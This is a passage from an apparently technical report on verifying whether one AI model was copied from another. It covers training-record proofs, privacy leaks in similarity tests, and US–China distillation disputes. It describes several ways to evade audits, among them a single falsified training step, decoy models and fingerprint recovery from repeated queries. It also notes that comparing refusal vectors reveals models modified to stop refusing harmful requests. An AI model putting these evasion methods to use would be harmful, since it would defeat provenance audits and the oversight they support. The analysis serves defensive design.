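Both systems check a sample of steps. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Sampling therefore protects well against the cheating that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had in mind, because hiding a larger training run than declared requires falsifying many steps.

Hiding a copied model might take only one false step. B could start from random weights, train honestly for a while, replace the weights with A's in a single step, and then continue honestly. In a run of 100,000 steps, a random sample of 1,000 steps would include that step only 1% of the time.

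The auditor could close this gap by limiting how far the weights may move in one step and requiring B to prove that every step stayed within the limit. Suppose the limit is one-thousandth of the distance between B's weights and A's. B would then need at least 1,000 false steps to cover that distance, which is 1% of the run, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The 2–10% estimate doesn't include these extra proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention proving every step in full as a possible upgrade, which would take more computation.

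### Where the initial weights come from

If B can choose its initial weights, it can choose A's. It could then commit to those weights and train from them using the data and method it committed to. Its proofs would all be valid, and they would accurately record B fine-tuning a stolen model.

The genesis proof doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that training began from $W_0$, not where $W_0$ came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of the initial weights to a future version. This gap is minor for their main purpose, but it would make the whole record useless in a descent dispute.

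B therefore has to start from random numbers that it didn't choose alone. It could commit to a random string of its own, then wait for a second string from someone else. B can't yet know who will accuse it, so the second string could come from a *public beacon*, a source of random numbers that nobody can predict and anyone can check afterwards. B's string keeps the initial weights secret, and the beacon's string prevents B from choosing them.

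A hash of the two strings gives a seed s, and a fixed rule turns the seed into weights. For weight number i, the rule might be

$$w_i = 0.02 \times g\big(H(s\,\|\,i)\big)$$

where the hash is read as a fraction between 0 and 1, and g converts that fraction into a draw from the standard bell curve. If the fraction is 0.84, g gives about 1.0, because 84% of draws from that curve fall below 1. The weight is then 0.02. B proves in zero knowledge that its committed initial weights follow the rule. Even if B tried a million seeds, it would have no realistic chance of getting weights that resemble A's.

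The parties must define the rule down to the last bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what a standard would have to settle, including how to draw from the bell curve, how to round the numbers and in what order to store them.

A developer can declare the wrong starting weights without trying to cheat. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined published training records from Pythia, a family of small open models. In some runs meant to have their own random start, certain weights in the initial file were unrelated to those of the standard Pythia-160M. One step later, they matched Pythia-160M's exactly, so something had reset them. The same weights in the finished models were scaled versions of the ones from step 1. Relying on the initial file would therefore have given the wrong origin for those weights. A genesis proof is meant to catch this kind of mismatch, since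 it ties the first training step to the committed starting weights.

It may also take little computation to check that a finished model was trained from the declared starting weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained language models. The models already strongly preferred particular tokens, which depended on the random seed. With one seed, a model with 1.2 billion weights predicted token 23,062 most often at every text length tested. With another seed, the same design preferred token 20,694, choosing it from about 50,000 tokens for 10.2% of the longest texts.

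Traces of these preferences survive training, and Li and colleagues used them to distinguish extensively trained models that differed only in their random start. In effect, this tests descent from the untrained model, and here B would want a positive result. The evidence comes from small models, and a copier who knew the seed might be able to train the same preferences into a stolen model. The check would therefore support a training record but couldn't replace one.

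### What a training record leaves open

This kind of record, like the certificates that AI chips could sign during training, can't cover a model that B has already finished training. B could instead show old saved versions of the model and rerun parts of the training between them. But without dated commitments, A could object that B had prepared those files after the accusation.

The design also doesn't cover mixtures of experts, which include Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and many other very large models. B would have to commit to the router's choice of experts for every token at every step, and the taps would have to parse traffic whose layout depended on those choices. Training across several data centers is also unsolved, because different parties may control the links between them.

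*Reinforcement learning* causes a different problem. Developers use it late in training to reward good answers, so the model learns from text it wrote itself. B would have to commit to the random seeds behind those answers and to the method of scoring them. If a second model scored them, that model would need a training record too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers.

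An ordinary descent test could partly fill this gap. Suppose B has a complete record for its base model but none for the reinforcement learning that followed. B holds both versions, so it can prove on its own that the final model descends from the recorded one. It would have to prove this for each part of the model, because a developer can transplant layers from another model, as the makers of StripedHyena-Nous-7B did with layers from Mistral-7B.

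A training record may also not be unique. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyze whether B followed the training route it declared, but they don't prove that no other route could lead to the same final weights. The taps make an invented route much harder to present, but they don't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine. If A and B both had valid records from independently drawn random starts and a descent test still found their models related, at least one record would probably be false, and the proofs alone wouldn't show which.

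Even a perfect record covers only one file. B could train a modest model under full inspection, prove every step of its history, and run the copied model on other machines. If B sells access to the copy, checks on the service's answers can reveal that they don't come from the inspected model. If B keeps the copy for internal use, A would have to find the machines.

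## What the similarity result reveals

Whichever method they use, A and B are supposed to learn nothing about each other's models except the test's output. But they can sometimes infer private information from the output itself. If two people use a perfectly secure protocol to compute their average salary and get $50,000, the one who earns $40,000 knows that the other earns $60,000.

The UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) separates *input privacy*, which concerns what the messages leak during a computation, from *output privacy*, which concerns what the result reveals about the data. Better cryptography improves only input privacy. Evans and colleagues list how to work out what people could infer from the output among the remaining problems in using secure computation. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that the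 output leaks the same information when a trusted third party or secure hardware does the computation. A and B therefore can't avoid this leakage by hiring an expert or using an enclave, even one whose hardware leaks nothing.

### How much each output can carry

An output with 100 possible values can tell A at most which of 100 cases holds, which is less than 7 bits of information. This gives a rough ranking of the results a descent test could return:

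| Output | What it shows | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer match | Which parts of one model correspond to which parts of the other | Thousands of bits per layer if it includes hidden units |
| Exact score | How similar the models are, to many decimal places | 64 bits for an 8-byte number |
| p-value from 99 reordered copies | Where the real model ranks among 100 | Under 7 bits |
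| Threshold verdict | Whether the score passed the limit | 1 bit |

A layer-by-layer match can expose how a developer built its model. When Zhu and colleagues matched Llama 3.2-3B to its ancestor, they could estimate which 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units Meta had kept in the first layer. The units came from all over the layer, not just the beginning. It takes about 14,000 bits per layer to list such a selection, and a rival could learn from the list which parts of a model are safe to remove.

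An exact score is less detailed, but it still reflects how heavily B retrained its model. Using HuRef's invariant terms, Zeng and colleagues scored Alpaca, a light fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, at 99.95 and Chinese-LLaMA, which had extensive further training in a new language, at 93.57.

Zhu and colleagues' p-values were practically zero for every related pair, so they reveal little beyond whether two models are related. But the matching test's p-value can be converted back into its rank correlation, so reporting it to many digits could disclose as much as an exact score.

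The differences matter more when someone can repeat the test. In *Exploit the Leak*, Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a secret list, (0, 1, 3, 2, 2), whose entries can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If an attacker learns only how many entries of each guess are wrong, finding the list takes on the order of 20 guesses. If the attacker learns which entries are wrong, three guesses are enough. The attacker tries all 0s, all 1s and all 2s, and any entry that is wrong every time must be a 3. If the system also shows the correct values, a single guess reveals the list.

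### Recovering a fingerprint from exact scores

Suppose B's fingerprint is (2, 7, 3), and the protocol gives A the exact inner product of that list with any list A enters. A enters (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) in three separate runs and gets 9, 10 and 5. If B's numbers are x, y and z, A knows that

$$x+y=9,\qquad y+z=10,\qquad x+z=5$$

The three results add up to 24. That counts each number twice, so x + y + z is 12. Subtracting each result from 12 gives z = 3, x = 2 and y = 7. The protocol worked correctly in every run, and A now has the whole fingerprint.

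A could even do this in one run. If A enters (1, 10, 100), the inner product is 2 + 70 + 300 = 372, and reading the digits backwards gives B's numbers, 2, 7 and 3. With a long list, the result would need more digits than the output can hold, so the output's precision limits how much A can learn from each run.

If the protocol returns cosines, A recovers B's list scaled to length 1, which is the form the test uses. For a list of d numbers, A needs at most d exact scores. Recovering the 512 numbers that HuRef turns into a picture would take 512 scores, and recovering its six tables would take about 101 million. A could then compare B's fingerprint with other models as often as it liked, without B's consent, but it wouldn't have B's model.

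Researchers have tried this on face-recognition logins, which store an encrypted list of numbers describing a user's face and compare it with a new list at each login. As *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) explains, every cosine the system reveals gives the attacker one linear equation in the secret numbers. In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered lists of 512 numbers almost perfectly from about 50 scores. So few were enough because faces vary much more in some directions than in others, and the researchers chose their inputs along the directions of greatest variation. Model fingerprints may also vary unevenly, in which case A would need fewer scores too.

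### A slower search with yes-or-no answers

A threshold verdict slows this attack but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, so scaling it to length 1 leaves just a direction on a circle. B's direction is 50 degrees, and the test returns "related" if the cosine is at least 0.5, which means the two directions are within 60 degrees of each other. Any input from −10 to 110 degrees is then reported as related.

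Say A has found that 30 degrees gets a yes. Two inputs that both get a yes can be at most 120 degrees apart, so A knows that 160 degrees would get a no. A tries the midpoint, 95 degrees, and gets a yes, so the edge is between 95 and 160. By repeatedly halving the range, A learns after five answers that the edge is between about 107 and 111 degrees. A search in the other direction finds the second edge near −10 degrees. B's direction is halfway between the edges, at 50 degrees.

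With d numbers, each point on the edge gives A one equation, because the cosine there equals the limit. Rahimi and colleagues put the average number of answers needed at

$$N=\frac{1}{m}+Pd$$

where m is the share of strangers' faces that the system wrongly accepts and P is the number of answers used to locate each edge point. With m at 0.1%, P at 20 and d at 512, the total is 1,000 + 10,240 = 11,240. At least 97.6% of the lists they recovered this way in each trial were nearly exact. An image generator that restricted the search to plausible faces cut the number of answers to about 2,000.

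A would find this harder against a descent test because A must first get a yes from the test. The face system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, but a random list of 512 numbers has less than a 1 in 10^30 chance of reaching a cosine of 0.5 with B's list. A would therefore need to start from a related model, which it has if B copied A's model or if both companies built on the same public model.

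The number of verdicts also limits how much A can learn, whatever inputs it chooses. A sequence of k yes-or-no answers has at most $2^k$ possible outcomes, so it carries at most k bits on average. The attack on faces is consistent with this limit, as it used roughly 20 bits for each of 512 numbers. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 16 trillion bits. Even at one verdict per second, A would need about 500,000 years to receive that many.

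Verdicts are therefore useless for copying a model, though thousands of them could reveal a short fingerprint. A single verdict on an agreed pair of models would satisfy premise 4 if B cared only about keeping its weights secret.

### What one bit can give away

B may also want to keep its model's origins secret. Suppose A enters the public model Llama 2 instead of its own and gets "related". A now knows that B built on Llama 2, which B may never have disclosed. If B broke Llama 2's license, that one-bit result could lead to a lawsuit. A could also enter the 18 base models from HuRef's experiments one at a time to find out which of them, if any, B used.

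The verdict can reveal a secret even if both sides enter the right models. If A and B had each confidentially licensed a base model from the same supplier, the test would report "related", and each company would learn who supplied the other. If the verdict became public, many people would probably take it as proof of theft.

How much A learns depends on what it enters and what it believed beforehand. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) measures this by how uncertain an attacker remains about the secret after seeing the output, for each input the attacker might choose. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B had used Llama 2, a reliable verdict would give A one bit of information. If A thought the chance was 1%, the verdict would give it only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer would nearly always be the expected no. But a yes would raise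 A's estimate from 1% to near certainty. B should therefore consider how much the most damaging answer would reveal, as well as the average.

### A single verdict or a permanent fingerprint

With a joint protocol, A and B learn one verdict about one pair of models, and both must take part again for any new comparison. If B instead publishes a fingerprint, anyone can compare it with any model, including models released or leaked years later. B can't limit the number of comparisons or withdraw the fingerprint.

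Zeng and colleagues did not publish HuRef's invariant terms because the terms could reveal a model's size and the statistics of its weights. The tables are the same size for every model, but they can still reveal the model's dimensions. If a model's embeddings have only 2,048 numbers each, at most 2,048 of a table's 4,096 rows can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. Anyone with the table could count the independent rows using standard software.

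HuRef publishes only the picture made from these tables, but that picture can still reveal a model's ancestry. The network that condenses the tables is public, so anyone can make pictures for all the open models and see which ones resemble B's. Zeng and colleagues' claim that no information leaks to the public in this process is therefore true only if ancestry is excluded.

#### What a similarity-preserving hash discloses

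The SimHash that Xu and Sheng propose publishing reveals the angle between any two models' fingerprints. Each bit depends on which side of a random plane the fingerprint lies, and such a plane separates two fingerprints at an angle of θ degrees with probability

$$P(\text{bits differ})=\frac{\theta}{180}$$

If a third of the bits differ, the angle is about 60 degrees and the cosine is about 0.5. With 512 bits, this estimate is within about 7 degrees of the true angle 95% of the time, or a cosine between 0.39 and 0.61. That is accurate enough to reveal most family relationships.

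Anyone can also make up a list, hash it and compare the result with B's hash. *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search* (2016) calls this a triangulation attack, because the estimated distances from several known points together locate the secret one. The attack works well on short lists, but even unlimited comparisons can't extract more than the 512 bits in the hash. For a refusal vector with 4,096 numbers, that is an eighth of a bit per number. A simple reconstruction from the hash would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 with the real vector.

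A refusal vector may also reveal that a model's safety training has been weakened. In Xu and Sheng's tests, two models modified to stop refusing harmful requests had a similarity of about 0.5 to their originals, while ordinary fine-tuned versions usually stayed well above that. Xu and Sheng consider this useful for detecting tampering. If B publishes a new hash with every version, outsiders could see when B weakened the model's safety training.

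Xu and Sheng also suggest having a trusted third party store the fingerprints privately and compare them only during a dispute. This compromise prevents the public from making open-ended comparisons, but everyone must depend on one institution to keep the fingerprints safe.

### Defenses and what they cost

The attack with exact scores requires inputs such as (1, 10, 100), which commitments can rule out. In the hybrid protocol, A must prove that its fingerprint came from the weights it committed to, so it can't enter an arbitrary list. It could still commit to a public model, or to weights designed to produce the fingerprint it wants, so B should accept only a commitment that predates the dispute and names the product. But this rule also prevents A and B from checking whether a shared public ancestor explains a "related" verdict, unless B agrees to another comparison and the disclosure it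 involves.

A limit on the number of comparisons is simple and effective. If B allows ten verdicts on a model, others can learn at most ten bits on average, far too few to recover a fingerprint. B has to count everyone's comparisons toward the limit, not just A's, because ten companies with ten verdicts each could pool their answers. The disadvantage is that the verdicts could run out before someone with a serious complaint comes forward.

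Rounding scores or using a coarse threshold gives only limited protection. If the protocol rounds scores to one decimal place, A can still search for the input at which 0.4 becomes 0.5. Xu and Sheng suggest a threshold of 0.2, which in their tests separated the unrelated models even from those with weakened safety training. A low threshold catches more distant descendants, but it also makes the first yes easier to get. For a list of 512 numbers, a random input would pass a threshold of 0.2 about once in 400,000 tries.

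#### Adding noise

B could also ask for random noise to be added to the score. *Differential privacy* is a standard way to calculate how much noise is needed to hide a given secret. Suppose B wants to hide any detail of its training that changes the score by at most 0.01. The procedure is *ε-differentially private* for such details if changing one of them makes any possible result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, which is about 2.7 times for ε = 1.

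The usual method draws the noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale b that sets how widely the noise spreads. The noise is lower than −t with probability

$$\tfrac12 e^{-t/b}$$

and higher than t with the same probability. For a single comparison, b has to be 0.01/ε, or 0.01. If B allows k comparisons, the simplest accounting divides ε equally among them, so b becomes 0.01k. With a limit of 0.5, a descendant whose true score is 0.95 escapes if the noise is below −0.45, and an unrelated model with a true score of 0 fails the test if the noise is above 0.5:

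| Comparisons allowed | Noise scale b | Chance of missing the descendant | Chance of accusing the unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20% | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 32% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 48% | 48% |

Noise can therefore hide fine details with almost no loss of accuracy if B allows only a few comparisons. With a thousand, the noise needed makes the verdict barely more accurate than chance. More careful accounting would reduce the noise needed for many comparisons, but not enough to make unlimited testing safe.

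Adding noise to the score can't usefully hide ancestry, because ancestry is what the test is meant to reveal. The score is about 1 higher if B's model is descended than if it is unrelated, so hiding that difference with ε = 1 requires a noise scale of about 1, even for a single comparison. That much noise would make the test wrong about a third of the time.

A and B also have to generate the noise jointly, because if A knew the number added, A could subtract it. And if the protocol drew fresh noise for every run without counting the runs, A could repeat the same comparison 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the typical error to a tenth.

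### When there is no verdict

A missing result can also reveal information. Durbet and colleagues point out that if a login system answers only when there is a match, getting no answer reveals that there was no match. Likewise, if B could see the result before A and stopped the protocol, A would suspect that the result was "related".

Even a refusal to take the test is evidence of copying. Suppose that 10 of 100 accused companies copied a model, and that 8 of those 10 refuse the test, along with 18 of the 90 innocent ones. Then 8 of the 26 companies that refuse are copiers, or 31%, compared with 10% of all the accused companies. But most of the companies that refuse are innocent, and may just want to hide a supplier or an undeclared base model.

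An error message can also reveal information about B's model. Thakur and Khoury's test works only on two models with the same number of layers and the same embedding size, so if the protocol reports that the models are incompatible, A learns that B's model has a different shape. If A could enter models of many shapes, it would eventually find B's. To limit this leak, the protocol could return the same "no verdict" message for every kind of failure and count each failed run toward the comparison limit. But then A couldn't tell whether a run failed because of an ordinary malfunction or because B had added a layer to avoid the test.

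## Disputes between rival states

Premise 5 requires A and B to accept the procedure and act on its result. A court can force two companies in the same country to do so, but no court can force two rival states. In 2026 the United States and China repeatedly accused each other's AI companies of copying, so these disputes are a realistic test of the premise.

### The accusations of 2026

In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI secrets, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights anyone can download. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with large-scale distillation. Chow points out in *Trump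 tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train Kimi K3.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, and a Moonshot employee joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained the whole model on Fable 5's answers, but they don't disprove the accusation, because fine-tuning takes far less data and time and Moonshot could have used some answers at the end of training.

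China's commerce ministry replied on July 27 that many American AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The report, from a Chinese state newspaper, gives no names or evidence for the claim. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports that US officials had threatened investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions, and that the ministry threatened countermeasures.

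On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

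The advisory is much more specific than Kratsios's accusation, but it contains at least one error. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025.

Chen and Li (2026), in another Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, object that the agencies provided no evidence. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and again threatened countermeasures. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

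### Why comparing weights wouldn't settle these claims

All of these claims concern distillation, which doesn't copy weights. If Anthropic compared the weights of Kimi K3 and Fable 5 and found no relationship, the US government could reply that it had never alleged that weights were copied.

The evidence for distillation is in files other than the weights. American companies have logs of who sent requests to their models, and Moonshot has its training data. A neutral expert could examine both under a protective order like those courts use. The logs might show that accounts linked to Moonshot had sent millions of questions, but not that Moonshot trained on the answers. Moonshot could show the expert a dataset with no Claude output in it. To show that it had used this dataset and no other, it would need a commitment to the dataset from before the training run and a proof of the training itself.

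The two governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. US officials call it theft, while China's commerce ministry calls it a common practice that American companies also use. Even if both sides agreed on what Moonshot did, they could still disagree about whether it was allowed. Stolen weights would be a simpler case, because neither government seems likely to publicly defend stealing a company's secret files.

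### Which models are secret

Most of the accused models that the agencies name are open. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and MiniMax's M2. The American models in the advisory are mostly secret, though the list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is open too. If someone alleged copied weights, the number of secrets would determine who could run the test:

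| Hypothetical claim | Reference model | Suspect model | Who could run the test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 descends from Claude Fable 5 | Secret | Open | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 descends from gpt-oss-20b | Open | Open | Anyone |
| A closed American model descends from Kimi K3 | Open | Secret | The American developer |
| An internal Chinese model descends from Claude Fable 5 | Secret | Secret | Nobody |

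In the first case, only the accuser's weights are secret. Anthropic has been able to compare the two models privately since Moonshot released Kimi K3. US officials still spoke of distillation in September, which weakly suggests that nobody had found a match, but Anthropic may not have looked, or may have had reasons to keep quiet.

If Anthropic found a match, it could publish the score with a zero-knowledge proof and reveal nothing else about Fable 5. Moonshot couldn't submit a decoy, because Kimi K3's weights are already public. But Anthropic could cheat by fine-tuning Kimi K3 slightly and presenting the result as Fable 5. To rule this out, Anthropic would need a commitment to Fable 5 dated before July 15 and proof that the committed weights produce the answers its customers get.

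The third case reverses the roles. China's commerce ministry couldn't run the test, but the accused American developer could prove the result on its own. It might admit the descent, because many American companies build on open Chinese models. Nearly 200 US startups have urged the US government not to cut off access to those models, according to Global Times. If the developer admitted the descent, the dispute would be about whether it had followed the license.

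Only the fourth case needs the joint protocols and guarded rooms. It is also the case where outsiders are least likely to know that the suspect model exists.

### What a claim of stolen weights would need

Suppose the United States claims that a Chinese laboratory copied a secret American model and uses the copy internally. A convincing case would need five things:

1. A particular suspect model, with evidence that the submitted file is the one the laboratory uses.
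2. A commitment to the American model that predates the alleged theft.
3. A positive descent test, on a threshold the two sides fixed beforehand.
4. A reason to reject innocent explanations, such as a license or a shared open ancestor.
5. Evidence of who took the weights and for whom.

The descent test can show only whether one model descends from another. Ordinary investigators would have to find out who had access to the files and where copies went. According to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case concerned Google's computing systems rather than a model's weights, but investigators of a weight theft would look for the same kinds of records.

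Even proof that a company used stolen weights wouldn't show that its government ordered the theft or knew about it. The company might have bought the weights from a criminal. The US agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a separate claim that no calculation on weights can test.

### How much a positive result proves

The value of a verdict depends partly on how plausible the accusation was before the test. Suppose 10% of such accusations are true, the test detects 95% of real descendants, and it wrongly flags 1% of independent models. Among 1,000 accusations, 100 are true and 900 are false. The test flags 95 of the true ones and 9 of the false ones, so the chance that a flagged model is a descendant is

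$$\frac{95}{95+9}\approx 91\%$$

Among the other 896 models, only 5 are descendants, or about 0.6%. The same test gives quite different answers if accusers are more careless or more careful:

| Share of accusations that are true | Chance of descent after "related" | Chance of descent after "not related" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 4.8% |

A 9% chance of punishing an innocent country is large when the punishment might be sanctions on a whole industry, so the false-alarm rate matters most in these disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir's results don't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a positive result would mean only a 78% chance that one model descends from the other.

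Chance matches aren't a realistic worry when p-values are as small as those Zhu and colleagues found for related models. But somebody could still load the wrong file, tamper with a computer or overlook a shared ancestor. If such problems produce a false "related" result in 1% of cases, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 1% however small the p-value is. States would therefore gain more from a second run on separate computers than from a more sensitive calculation.

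More comparisons also make a false alarm more likely. The US agencies list 18 models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. If someone compared all 18 with a Moonshot model that descended from none of them, and each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. An accuser should therefore have to name one reference model in advance.

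Decoys can make the results even less informative. Suppose 80 of the 100 guilty parties submit an independently trained model as a decoy. The test then catches about 20 guilty parties and still flags 9 innocent ones, so a positive result means about a 69% chance of guilt. After a negative result, the chance of guilt is about 8%, hardly lower than the 10% before the test. If the procedure can't establish which model is in dispute, a negative result is therefore almost useless for clearing anyone.

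### Why an innocent state might refuse

An innocent government may have reasons to refuse a test even if its weights would stay secret. The verdict could reveal an undisclosed base model, and the tested model might belong to an army or intelligence service that doesn't want to confirm the model exists. The government might also expect that agreeing to one test would bring demands for more, since making an accusation takes much less effort than answering one.

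A government may not know whether an accusation against one of its country's laboratories is true. If the US government accused a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would have to ask the laboratory, which might lie. If the Chinese government then agreed to a test, it would risk public humiliation over something it neither ordered nor knew about. The US government would have the same problem if an American company were accused.

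The accuser's intentions matter as well. Suppose being cleared is worth 1 unit to an innocent state and a false "related" verdict would cost it 50. With a 1% false-alarm rate, its average result from taking the test is

$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 50=0.49$$

so the test is worth taking if the other costs are below 0.49. But if the accuser would keep most of its sanctions whatever the verdict, being cleared might be worth only 0.3. The average is then about −0.2, and the innocent state does better to refuse. An accuser who wants the other side to agree should therefore promise in advance to withdraw the accusation and specific penalties after a negative result.

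A state's refusal to allow a test is weak evidence of guilt, because innocent states also have many reasons to refuse. If 90% of guilty states and 80% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises a 10% chance of guilt to only about 11%. Refusal would be stronger evidence if both states had already agreed to a procedure that protected their secrets, because an innocent state would then have fewer reasons to back out.

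### Why a guilty state might agree

A guilty state could submit a decoy model and get an official finding that its model is independent. This would serve the state better than refusing the test, since it could cite the finding whenever the accusation came up again.

With the same numbers, a guilty state gains 1 if the decoy works and loses 50 if someone exposes it. Submitting a decoy benefits the state on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. So imperfect checks on which file was submitted can still deter a decoy. But a state that keeps the copied model on a secret machine may well believe that its risk is below 2%, and if exposure would do it little harm, it can accept a higher risk.

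A guilty state might also agree to a test in order to delay it. It could argue for months about thresholds, chips and neutral experts while its laboratory trained a replacement for the copied model. If the two sides agreed on the procedure before any dispute, they would have much less to argue about.

#### What each side gains from a public verdict

A positive verdict could help the accuser persuade its allies to join in sanctions. It could also prove a theft that the accuser had discovered through spies, without exposing them. But it would publicly confirm that the accuser's security had failed. A negative verdict would make the accuser's earlier statements look reckless, and the accuser might have to withdraw penalties it wanted to keep for other reasons.

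A finding of no descent helps the accused state most if its companies are trying to sell abroad, since foreign customers may worry about sanctions. It may help very little at home, where the state can already dismiss the accusation as an attack by a rival. If neither side much wants a verdict, both may prefer that the accusation remain impossible to check.

A confidential verdict would reduce embarrassment. The two governments could learn the result together and settle the matter privately, for example by having the laboratory stop using the model. But either could leak the result or lie about it. The testers could sign the verdict and give each government a copy, so that either could expose a lie by the other.

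### Who could run the test

Existing proposals for verifying AI agreements describe most of the equipment a descent test would need. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues describe overlapping layers of verification that use the security features of AI chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. The trusted cluster they describe, or Scher and Thiergart's mutually trusted data center, could hold both models during a test.

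A descent test could also help such agreements cover updated models. A developer that made even a small update after a safety evaluation would fail the hash comparison that Scher and Thiergart suggest. A descent test could show that the updated model came from the evaluated one, and the developer could produce the proof by itself. The test wouldn't show that the update was safe, but inspectors would know which earlier evaluation results to consult.

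Another possible rule would limit how much computing power a country may use to train a model. A laboratory could evade it by starting from a copied model and reporting only the fine-tuning. Inspectors could compare the model's weights with those of other registered models, but this would miss copies of unregistered models.

The choice of institution is more difficult. Government AI institutes have experience with secret models, and Britain's has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic, but Beijing would hardly regard a close American ally as neutral. Even an allied institute can't count on access. Chen and Li cite a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test its latest model before release. A company reluctant to allow that test is unlikely to volunteer its weights for testing in a room that China helps to guard.

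Washington would oppose a United Nations body. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A temporary panel looks more realistic. Each side could appoint one expert, and those two could choose a third from a country that both states accept. That country could also supply the third cluster of computers in the guarded room.

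#### What the US–China talks provide for

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about inspecting models. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the leaders agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed that its purpose is to "exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost the same except that the American one uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

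After the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announced agreements requires a company to submit a model or a government to accept a verdict.

The incident channel could still be useful in a dispute over stolen weights. Washington could raise the claim there first and give Beijing time to question the laboratory before either government took a public position. The two sides could also use the dialogue to agree on a format for dated commitments, which would require much less trust to exchange than the models themselves.

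### Would states use it?

One argument for the test is that it would make accusations more precise. An accuser would have to name two models, show a dated commitment to one of them and accept a threshold before seeing the score. Kratsios named two models but showed no commitment and accepted no threshold. If allies and courts came to expect all three, governments might make fewer careless claims about stolen weights, and an innocent company could clear itself without disclosing its weights.

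A test might also deter theft. Further training doesn't easily hide descent, as the Llemma case showed, so a laboratory that expected a test would find it risky to sell or release a stolen model. That risk would make the theft less worthwhile, but it would matter less to a government that wanted the model only for secret use.

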